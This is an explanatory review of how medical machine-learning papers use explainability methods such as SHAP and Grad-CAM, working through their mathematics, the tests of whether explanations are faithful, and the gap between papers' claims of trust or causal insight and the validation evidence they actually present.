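# Explainable AI in medical machine-learning papers: is it supported by external validation and clinical testing?

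## What does a medical paper claim when it calls its model explainable?

Explainable artificial intelligence in medicine means giving people some account of why a computer model made its prediction. The model may estimate a patient's risk of dying in intensive care, or the chance that an X-ray shows a tumour. The explanation is often a chart of the measurements that most affected that patient's prediction. It can also be a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model), a few similar past cases, or a written rationale.

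A medical prediction model takes facts about a patient and returns the probability that a condition is present or that some event will happen later. Doctors use this probability to decide, for example, whether to send the patient for more tests. Familiar examples are the Framingham score for heart disease and the FRAX score for fractures. Prediction models are much older than the wish to explain them, but machine learning has made new ones quick to produce. According to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on reporting such models, researchers publish thousands of models a year, and they published at least 731 covid-19 prediction studies in the first twelve months of the pandemic.

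Many of the newer models are black boxes, a term that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses for any model that is too complicated for a human to follow or that a company keeps secret. XGBoost, an algorithm common in medical papers, adds together the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, which is too many for a person to follow. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that researchers run on a black box after they have trained it. An inherently interpretable model doesn't need a separate method because it is short enough to read. For example, *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* presents rules for children with blunt torso injuries as a list of if-then statements with fewer than ten steps, which a doctor can work through at the bedside.

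### The usual paper

Most papers that call a medical model explainable use post hoc explanations, and they follow a similar procedure. It is standard enough that *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) teaches it in ten steps. The paper's worked example is another team's model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care. That team compared eight algorithms on a public database, kept the best, added SHAP plots and put a risk calculator on the web.

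One example is *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* (Zhou, Luo and Du, 2026), which aimed to detect a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber from electrocardiograms (ECGs). The study used 11,692 existing ECGs from 1989 to 1996, which three existing programs had each reduced to between 529 and 782 measurements. Zhou, Luo and Du trained four algorithms and compared them by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). XGBoost scored highest, at 0.986, while logistic regression, a traditional statistical method, scored 0.974 on the same measurements.

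Zhou and colleagues then used SHAP to explain the model's predictions. SHAP divides each prediction into shares, one for each input. Age and measurements of the T wave, the part of the trace that reflects the heart muscle resetting after a beat, were among the inputs with the largest shares. Cardiologists already associate T-wave changes with a thickened heart. From this, Zhou and colleagues concluded that their method combines accuracy with transparency and offers "a practical pathway" into routine ECG reading.

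A model does not have to perform well to be called explainable. In *Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine algorithms on 4,108 people from a Chinese screening programme, and the best AUROC was 0.672. They also added SHAP plots and wrote that showing a patient such a plot "builds clinical trust", although they had not tested the plots with any clinician or patient. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* describes SHAP as by far the most widely adopted method of its kind in the medical literature, and heart surgery researchers now report it routinely, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*.

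Both the ECG team and the polyp team tested their models by internal validation, that is, on patients from the same source as the training data. Zhou and colleagues used cross-validation. They split the records into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Ye and colleagues set aside a fifth of their participants as an "independent validation dataset", but these participants came from the same programme and the same months, and the team also used them to choose the risk cutoff for referral. External validation is a harder test, in which researchers apply the finished model, unchanged, to patients from another place, period or population. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call it "important but often neglected". Performance can drop a lot in external validation.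 *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models for infection after abdominal surgery, includes one whose AUROC fell from 0.78 internally to 0.60 externally.

The line between internal and external validation is not always clear. In *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, Nguyen and Mittal (2026) trained a model on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on records from 2001 to 2012. They call this temporal external validation, though they warn that both sets come from one hospital. The periods also overlap from 2008 to 2012.

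AUROC does not measure whether the predicted risks are the right size, which a doctor needs to know. That is calibration, the match between predicted risk and observed frequency. Among patients given a 20% risk, about one in five should turn out to have the condition. Halving every predicted risk would change the number each patient gets but leave the ranking of patients, and so the AUROC, the same. Zhou and colleagues did not formally assess calibration, and a SHAP plot cannot make up for that because it only divides up the number the model produced.

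### Six claims in one word

The word "explainable" in a medical paper can imply at least six claims about the model's explanations: that they describe the model correctly, agree with medical knowledge, reveal causes of disease, earn clinicians' trust, improve clinicians' decisions, and improve patients' outcomes. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) draws similar distinctions and argues that evidence for one property should prompt researchers to test the others, not replace those tests.

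A paper may claim that its explanation describes the model correctly, a property called faithfulness. As Rudin stresses, this concerns how the model works, not how the world works, so researchers can test it without involving doctors or patients. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), written by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes several tests. Researchers can scramble what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes, as it should. They can delete the input that the explanation ranks first and check that the prediction changes more than it does when any other input is deleted. They can also try the explanation method on a simple model whose reasoning is already known.

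Passing such tests does not make the model medically sensible. Lago and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap highlighting that information would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would be faithful, and useful because it would expose a bad model. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026) has a milder version of this problem. It defines remission partly by whether a current blood-sugar measure is below a threshold, and it also uses that measure as a model input. A correct explanation would show that the model relies partly on a measure that defines the outcome, which Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge.

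Some papers claim that their model's explanations agree with medical knowledge, which researchers usually call plausibility. To establish this, they would have to compare the explanations with what experts marked or wrote down beforehand, and say in advance what would count as disagreement. The common practice is less strict. *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (2025) seeks to demonstrate that its models are trustworthy by taking the three most influential inputs for each disease and looking for support in the medical literature. Zhou and colleagues go further and write that their SHAP results "validate our models' decision-making processes" because the results fit established cardiology.

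That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The diagnoses in the ECG data came from cardiologists reading ECGs, not from scans of the heart, a limitation that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained to reproduce those readings will use the features cardiologists look for, whether or not the patient's heart is enlarged. Judging agreement loosely can also hide a conflict. In the polyp study, the contribution of waist size to predicted risk fell steeply above about 85 cm, yet Ye and colleagues write that this threshold "aligns closely" with research in which people with larger waists have *more* polyps.

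A plausible explanation also may not be faithful to what the model computed. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* draws on work by the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg, who call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, regardless of whether the model is right or the explanation reflects its computation. For example, most radiologists would find it reasonable if a method always highlighted the lungs on a chest X-ray, but they would learn nothing about the model from it.

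**Revealing causes.** A doctor who sees potassium at the top of a SHAP chart may consider correcting the patient's potassium. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* discusses a study of a severe gallbladder infection in which SHAP identified low potassium or sodium as an important predictor. Of the patients with the severe form, 87.7% had low values, against 48.1% of the others. The low values might contribute to the disease, but they might equally reflect how ill the patients already were, their treatment, or the timing of the blood sample. SHAP cannot distinguish between these explanations because it divides a prediction among the model's inputs, and the prediction would be just as good in every case. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, notes that a high SHAP value may point to an unmeasured proxy rather than a direct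 cause.

Evidence about causes has to come from a trial that changes the factor, or from an observational study that states its assumptions about what else could produce the association and adjusts for it. Ye and colleagues had neither when they described the effect of body mass index as moving "from protective to causative" above 25. They state in their limitations that a study like theirs, which measured everything at one time, cannot establish cause.

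**Earning clinicians' trust.** Evidence for this claim has to come from clinicians. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular staff, who mostly liked SHAP charts. One clinician approved because the top-ranked blood test "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. The first remark suggests that some of the trust came from the chart looking plausible, and a chart can look plausible when the prediction is wrong. Trust helps patients only if clinicians follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. An interview about whether people like a chart cannot measure that.

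**Improving decisions.** The standard test of whether an aid improves decisions is a reader study, in which clinicians judge the same or comparable cases with and without the aid and researchers count the errors under each condition. To test an explanation, the study has to compare the prediction alone with the same prediction plus its explanation. Stan and colleagues ask for this comparison because any improvement might otherwise come from the prediction. Lago and colleagues hold that only studies with medical professionals can show whether an explanation is useful. Zhou and colleagues leave such studies to future work, and Nguyen and Mittal acknowledge that they did not examine how clinicians understand or use their SHAP output.

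An explanation may also make no difference to a decision. Ye and colleagues illustrate their tool with SHAP plots for a "low-risk" person, with a predicted risk of 0.143, and a "high-risk" person, at 0.178. Both are below the model's baseline prediction of 0.198 but above the 0.1395 cutoff for priority colonoscopy, so they would get the same recommendation, though the plots show different reasons for it.

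**Improving outcomes.** Even a good reader study usually takes place away from the ward, using stored cases, so its results don't affect those patients' care. An impact study tests whether using a model changes the care people receive or their health afterwards, ideally by randomly assigning patients or hospitals to care with or without the model. To measure the effect of the explanation itself, both groups would need the model, but only one would get the explanation. A better decision can still fail to help the patient if it doesn't lead to an effective treatment. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* says that a useful prediction model must predict better than the alternatives and give results that someone can act on to benefit the patient or the health system.

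### Claims and limitations in the same paper

Researchers often acknowledge these limits, though not always in the part of the paper that people read first. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* refers in its subtitle to bridging the gap between machine-learning performance and "Clinical Trust", but acknowledges under limitations that the model's clinical utility "remains theoretical" and that its effect on physicians' decisions is unknown. Zhou and colleagues cite Rudin in support of interpretable models and count their own XGBoost model with SHAP as one, but Rudin argues against combining a black box with an explanation added afterwards, as their model does.

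Algeffari and colleagues are more careful than most. They compared 14 algorithms on 233 patients, and they warn that their best AUROC, 0.889, comes from a test set of only 23. They also state that SHAP values do not imply causation. Five clinicians rated their explanations fairly favourably, but the researchers wrote that this "should not be taken as evidence of clinical benefit". One of the clinicians, an endocrinologist, worried that colleagues without training in data science would mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. In their discussion, the researchers list external validation, calibration and a test of whether the model improves patients' outcomes as work still to do, but they also write that SHAP makes the model's output "more transparent and actionable".

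## How is a SHAP explanation computed, and what does it say about a patient?

SHAP comes from a problem in game theory, which is how to divide what several players earn together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player the average amount they add to the total when they join, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to machine learning under the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The players are the model's inputs, and the total they share is the prediction for one patient. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that three earlier methods had also used Shapley's rule.

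### The formula

The SHAP value of input *i*, written φᵢ, is

φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all M! orders in which they can be added. S is the set of inputs that come before *i* in a given order, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction given only the values of the inputs in S. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction from adding the value of input *i*. Lundberg and Lee's formula gives the same result but groups the orders that share the same S, so each bracket has a weight of |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!.

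Take a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from two signs, high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and low blood pressure. The predicted risk is 10% with neither sign, 25% with high lactate only, 20% with low blood pressure only, and 50% with both. For a patient with both signs, there are two possible orders:

| Order | Points for lactate | Points for blood pressure |
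|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 25 − 10 = 15 | 50 − 25 = 25 |
| Blood pressure first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The two values add up to 40 points, the full rise from 10% to 50%. Alone, the signs would add 15 and 10 points. The other 15 points appear only when a patient has both signs, and SHAP splits them equally. Lactate's 22.5 points are therefore the average of the effect of adding high lactate to a patient with no signs (15 points) and the effect of removing it from this patient (30 points).

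An equal split is a convention, though many people find it natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 online participants a small model in which a disease risk score averaged 20 but rose to 80 in someone with both fever and a cough. When asked to divide the 60 extra points between the two symptoms, participants most often divided them equally, as SHAP does.

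Lundberg and Lee also give a mathematical argument for SHAP. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof shows how to divide v once someone has chosen it, but leaves open what the model should be compared with and what "knows only the inputs in S" means for a model that needs all its inputs.

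### The baseline

The example above started from a patient with neither sign, but SHAP usually starts from the average prediction over some group of patients, which changes the numbers. If half of the patients have high lactate and half have low blood pressure, independently of each other, the average prediction is 26.25%. That leaves only 23.75 points to divide for the patient with both signs. Lactate now gets 13.1 points and blood pressure gets 10.6.

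A patient with high lactate but normal blood pressure has a predicted risk of 25%, just below the average. SHAP assigns +9.4 percentage points to lactate and −10.6 to blood pressure. Normal blood pressure would have received zero against the original baseline. Neither value is wrong, but they come from different comparisons, so a doctor can't interpret the minus sign without knowing the comparison group.

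In a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of each input is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. A 60-year-old in a study with an average age of 60 would get a SHAP value of zero for age, even if the model relied heavily on age. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values and describes those that use a single fixed reference as highly sensitive to the researcher's choice of reference.

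### When two inputs carry the same information

To compute v(S), SHAP has to replace the inputs it treats as unknown. Interventional SHAP replaces them with values from other patients, whether or not those values fit this patient's known inputs. Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, notes that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of each other. Medical measurements are rarely independent, so the two versions usually give different explanations for the same patient.

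Consider a model that uses only lactate. It predicts a 10% risk when lactate is low and 50% when it is high, and the average prediction is 30%. The dataset also contains a second variable that is an exact copy of lactate, which the model ignores. For a patient with high lactate, the two versions give:

| Treated as known | Interventional prediction | Conditional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
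| Lactate only | 50% | 50% |
| Copy only | 30% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |
| **SHAP value of lactate** | **20 points** | **10 points** |
| **SHAP value of the copy** | **0 points** | **10 points** |

The versions differ only when the copy is known and lactate isn't. Interventional SHAP then draws lactate from the whole group, so the expected prediction stays at 30%. Conditional SHAP draws it only from patients with the same copy value, so lactate is high and the expected prediction rises to 50%. Conditional SHAP therefore gives the copy half the credit, although the model doesn't use it.

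*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example with the same structure to argue that the conditional version is a mistake, since an explanation of a model shouldn't credit an input that the model ignores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. It describes a linear model trained on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input, so interventional SHAP gave it zero credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model uses.

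Chen and colleagues then tried both versions on two practical tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to average values, and the predicted risk fell much faster when interventional SHAP ranked the inputs. In the other task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and conditional SHAP found more of the 40. So the interventional version is better for explaining a particular model, which is the stated aim of most medical papers, and the conditional version may be better for finding candidates for further research. However, the interventional version may use predictions for impossible patients, such as someone with a very large waist and a very low BMI, even though the model's training data included no one like that.

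Real medical models contain near-copies too. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) predicted live births from 7,773 cycles of fertility treatment. Its eight inputs included an embryo quality score from 1 to 5 and the number of embryos transferred. The scoring rule uses 1 and 3 only for single transfers, and 2, 4 and 5 only for double transfers, so anyone who knows the score also knows the number. The SHAP ranking still listed the number of embryos separately, with an average size of 0.143, compared with 0.451 for the quality score. A model could make exactly the same predictions without using the number of embryos, and interventional SHAP would then give that input a value of zero. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (Komatsu, 2026) warns more generally that importance rankings can differ between models trained on the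 same data.

A methods section that mentions only "SHAP" does not specify which version the researchers used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional expectations, but proposed assuming that inputs are independent to make the calculation easier, which gives the interventional version. Sarpong and Commey want papers to report such choices alongside the results.

### Decision trees and log odds

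With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets S, and SHAP needs a prediction for each of them. For most kinds of model, software therefore tests a sample of the sets and estimates the rest. Models built from decision trees, such as XGBoost, allow a shortcut, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in a 2018 paper. The algorithm runs the patient's data down each tree. When it reaches a question about an unknown input, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training patients went each way. It tracks all the sets at once instead of starting again for each one. Each explanation took 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs.

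This means that adding SHAP plots to a medical XGBoost model takes little computation. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues call the values exact in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), meaning that the values contain no sampling error. The values still depend on how the software treats unknown inputs. The 2019 program followed the tree's branches by default and offered an option that treated the inputs as independent. Janzing and colleagues report that its developers later changed it to match the interventional view.

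SHAP values for tree models are often in log odds instead of percentage points. An XGBoost classifier adds up the outputs of its trees in log odds, then converts the total to a probability. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 50% is 0 and 10% is about −2.2. The SHAP values of a ten-year survival model in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021), for example, are on the log-odds scale. For the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, the values on this scale would be 1.24 and 0.95 instead of 22.5 and 17.5 percentage points.

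The same change in log-odds can mean very different changes in risk. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% risk to 73%, but a 1% risk to only 2.7%. A long bar on a SHAP plot may therefore represent a change too small to affect a low-risk patient's care.

### Reading the plots

Papers usually show three kinds of SHAP plot. One of them, the waterfall plot, explains a single patient's prediction. It starts at the baseline and ends at the model's output, with a bar for each input showing how much that input raised or lowered the prediction. Together, the bars add up to the difference between the baseline and the output. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression*, a study of chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women, gives these values for two participants. Both start at a baseline of 9.3%. The woman with lung disease ends at 55.1%, and the woman without it ends at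 1.0%.

A summary plot shows all the patients together. Each input has a row, and each dot in the row is one patient. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour is the value of the input, usually red for high and blue for low. If the red dots for age lie on the right, the model predicts higher risks for older people. The inputs are normally ranked by their average SHAP value, ignoring plus and minus signs. In *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, which predicts calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, the top five inputs were age, sex, high blood pressure, pulse and fatty liver disease. This average can hide an input that strongly affects the predictions for a few patients. For example, an input with a SHAP value of 2 for 1% of patients and 0 for everyone else has an average of only 0.02.

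A dependence plot shows one input in more detail, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the fertility study, the average SHAP value of a woman's age was +0.02 at 37, −0.16 at 38, −0.51 at 40 and −2.33 at 45. Individual SHAP values for age ranged from −2.72 to +1.99. These can't be changes in probability, because a probability can't change by more than 1. On the log-odds scale, a SHAP value of −2.33 divides the predicted odds of a live birth by about ten.

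Such a curve crosses zero where the input leaves the prediction at the baseline, so the crossing point is not a medical threshold. If Fu and colleagues had used an older group of women as the baseline, the curve would have crossed zero at a later age, with no change in anyone's fertility. The steep fall after 40 is more informative because it doesn't depend on where zero lies.

In *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted disability after a brain haemorrhage from scans and clinical data on 254 patients. Their plots show this kind of crossing, in which the model's prediction moves from below its baseline to above it, but they interpret it as a change in what an input does. They write that most of their scan measurements shift from "protective to risk-promoting effects" above critical values.

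### Why a large SHAP value is not a treatment target

As the potassium example showed, a high SHAP value doesn't establish that correcting a measurement would help the patient. It doesn't even show how much entering a normal value would change the model's prediction. In the example with lactate and low blood pressure, lactate had a SHAP value of 22.5 percentage points, but entering a normal lactate would lower the predicted risk by 30 points, from 50% to 20%.

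The prediction can also change without any change in the patient. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the numbers that go into an algorithm from the real characteristics they describe. The "intervention" in interventional SHAP changes only the numbers. If someone typed a normal lactate into the record by mistake, the predicted risk would fall to 20%, but the patient would be just as ill as before.

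The lung disease study has an example of a proxy, an input that predicts the outcome because it is connected with something else. Working women generally got a lower predicted risk. The model predicts whether a woman already has a diagnosis, and lung disease can force people to stop working, so employment may well be a result of healthy lungs. Finding a job would lower a woman's predicted risk without improving her lungs. Smoking, which is on the same chart, does damage the lungs, but doctors know that from other research.

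A proxy, like low potassium in the gallbladder study, may also reflect how ill patients are or how doctors treat them. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of people taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, includes this warning about its own most influential inputs. According to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, advising patients to change a lifestyle factor to prevent cancer could mislead them if the factor is only a proxy for something nobody can change.

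*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents a version of SHAP that uses knowledge of which inputs causally affect which others, so that an input can get credit for its indirect effects. Researchers must supply that knowledge, and the method still explains the model's prediction, not the patient's outcome. Sarpong and Commey write that the assumptions needed to interpret ordinary SHAP values causally are rarely stated and even less often true.

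### What recent papers do with the caveat

Many recent papers, including the lung disease, heart calcium and GLP-1 studies, warn that SHAP values are not causal. Fu and colleagues go further than most, explaining that their data are observational, that several inputs are correlated, and that a high SHAP value for embryo quality or age is no evidence that changing either would change the chance of a live birth.

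Other papers give the same warning and then use SHAP to suggest what to change. *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus* states that SHAP values describe associations with the predicted probability, not biological causes. It then ranks six "modifiable" factors, including diet, sleep and smoking, and simulates changes to them. The paper carefully describes these as changes to the model's inputs, intended to help with screening. But the data come from a single point in time, so the simulation can estimate only what the model would predict for someone who already sleeps better, not what would happen if a poor sleeper started sleeping well.

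*An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects SHAP directly to treatment advice. The model estimates a patient's risk of early signs of cognitive decline, including a syndrome that combines slow walking with memory complaints. A set of rules then turns the predicted risks and the patient's five largest SHAP values into recommendations. For example, if the predicted probability of the syndrome is above 0.6 and walking speed is among the top five inputs, the system recommends aerobic and strength training.

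Wang and colleagues say that their model's inputs are not causal risk factors, and that clinical guidelines, not the SHAP ranking, justify the advice. This is a reasonable defence of recommending exercise, which may be good for anyone with the syndrome, but it doesn't justify using SHAP to decide who gets the recommendation. That would require evidence that exercise helps patients more when walking speed is among their top five inputs than when it isn't, and they present none. Slow walking is also part of the definition of the syndrome, so it was likely to rank highly. The system also ranks SHAP values by size, ignoring sign, so an input can reach the top five because it lowers the patient's predicted risk.

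The system's advice matched clinicians' past decisions 86.3% of the time, so it resembles existing practice. Doctors can override it, and Wang and colleagues call it a prototype that still needs clinical validation. Earlier in the paper, they ask readers not to interpret walking speed, brain volume and a protein in the spinal fluid as causal risk factors, but in their conclusion they call these "the most significant risk factors".

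Luo and colleagues put their own warning in a section called "SHAP and causal inference analysis". They also changed a borderline patient's scan measurements in the model, and the predicted risk changed a lot. They took this as evidence that uneven density within the bleed carries independent information about recovery. The experiment shows that the model uses those measurements, but the predicted risk would also have changed if the model had been wrong to use them.

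## Do the explanations describe the model correctly?

Researchers can check the SHAP values of a two-input model by hand. Explanations of a network that reads X-rays are harder to check because researchers don't already know which parts of an image the network relied on. They can test faithfulness by deliberately changing something, such as an input, the model's weights or the training data, and checking that the explanation responds as it should. Many medical papers instead compare the explanation with what a doctor would point to, which is easier but measures agreement with doctors rather than faithfulness to the model.

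### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, a type of model that turns an image into many small grids, each recording where the network found some pattern. Their network turned an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells. To explain a finding such as an enlarged heart, Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the network's score for that finding would rise if the grid's values rose slightly. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to cover the X-ray.

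Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 2 and −1. A cell with the values 3 and 4 gets a weighted total of 2 and lights up. A cell with the values 1 and 4 gets −2 and stays blank, although it holds evidence against the finding.

Chapagai and colleagues point out that in this kind of network, the cell totals add up to the finding's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, if the negative totals are kept. So Grad-CAM represents the last step of the calculation fairly faithfully. It is less informative about the earlier steps, because each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels and earlier layers can mix in information from outside that square. A bright patch over a lung therefore doesn't prove that the network used only the lung.

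### Deleting the most important inputs

A deletion test removes inputs one at a time, from the highest ranked by the explanation to the lowest, and measures how quickly the model's confidence in its prediction falls. If the explanation is faithful, the first few deletions should cause most of the drop. An insertion test starts with no inputs and adds them back in the same order.

As with SHAP, researchers have to replace each missing input with something. A black square over part of a lung makes an image unlike any the model saw in training, so the square itself may change the prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative called Remove and Retrain, which retrains the model without the deleted inputs. This avoids the unfamiliar images, but the retrained model is not the one doctors would use.

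A correct explanation can also fail a deletion test. Suppose a model predicts a high risk when either of two blood tests is high. For a patient with two high results, deleting one of them doesn't change the prediction, even though the model uses both.

People can find an explanation unclear even when it scores well on a deletion test. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues put their eight versions of Shapley values through deletion and insertion tests, then showed them to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, in a blinded, randomised experiment with 3,735 case reviews. Some cases came with no explanation, for comparison. The version that did best on deletion replaced missing inputs with zero, and a different version did best on insertion. The odds that participants rated an explanation as clear were 43% lower than average for the first version and 32% lower for the second. The version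 they found clearest tied for the lowest insertion score.

None of the eight versions reliably made the participants' decisions more accurate, but several made the participants more confident. With conditional SHAP, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% greater than with no explanation. Most of the cases were financial, so doctors might react differently. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a faithfulness score as evidence that an explanation is useful, or a clarity rating as evidence that it describes the model correctly.

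### Scrambling the model

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a more basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took several trained networks and replaced the weights (the numbers learned in training) with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They then compared the heatmaps from before and after.

Plain gradients, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel, changed a lot, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper pictures, hardly changed. Their heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without a trained model. Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, for example, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values was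 no longer related to the original.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the networks could only memorise them. The networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. In medicine, this would be like assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random, training a model on them, and getting heatmaps that still appeared to explain the diagnoses.

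A method that fails these tests may be reproducing features of the image instead of explaining the model, but whether a method passes depends partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. This time Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

Passing the weight test is also only weak evidence that a heatmap is correct, because a heatmap can change when the model changes and still be wrong. Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on their convolutional network and on a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. After they randomised only the final layer, the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer, so both passed. They still judged Grad-CAM a weak explainer for the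 transformer, partly because it agreed poorly with two other methods.

### Planting a false cue

Researchers can check explanations against a known fault by building a model that has one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort children's hand X-rays by bone age, after pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they pasted it onto other children's X-rays. The faulty networks switched to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for networks trained without the tag.

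A correct heatmap for a faulty network would highlight the tag and nothing else. The researchers scored four methods, not including Grad-CAM, on how closely their heatmaps resembled this ideal. A score of 1 meant identical, and anything above 0.75 counted as high. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for hand X-rays and from 0.47 to 0.76 for knee X-rays, so the methods found the tag, but imprecisely.

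But the heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the model didn't rely on it. For hand X-rays with a tag, heatmaps of the *normal* networks still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal. A doctor who saw the tag highlighted might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model relied on it. When the false cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods detected it reliably.

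Planting a cue is probably the most direct of the tests, since the researchers know what the model relies on. Its main limit is that a planted cue is simple and strong, while a real model may combine many weak cues. A method that finds a planted tag may be worse at finding those.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers often evaluate heatmaps by comparing them with radiologists' outlines, which show where the disease is but may not match the area the model used. In a 2022 study, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays with ten conditions, including fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. According to *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same images separately to provide a human score for comparison. Harvard Medical School's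 *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that the heatmaps consistently did worse than the radiologists.

Chapagai and colleagues tested their own two models on 520 findings from that benchmark. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When radiologists chose a point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

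A miss can mean either that the heatmap misrepresents the model or that the model relied on something outside the outline, and the score can't distinguish between these. *MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray model from 2026, avoids this problem by classifying small patches of the image separately and combining the results. Its map is part of the calculation, so when the map misses the disease, the model has missed it too. Its average AUROC over the ten conditions was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network.

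A hit can also be misleading. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the convolutional network's heatmaps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the hospital where the model was trained. The heart is in much the same place on every chest X-ray, so a map that was always brightest there would also do well. For thickening of the lining around the lungs, which is thin and can appear in many places, the hit rate was 5.3% at two Vietnamese hospitals. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, heatmap methods beat a position-only baseline on a minority of findings.

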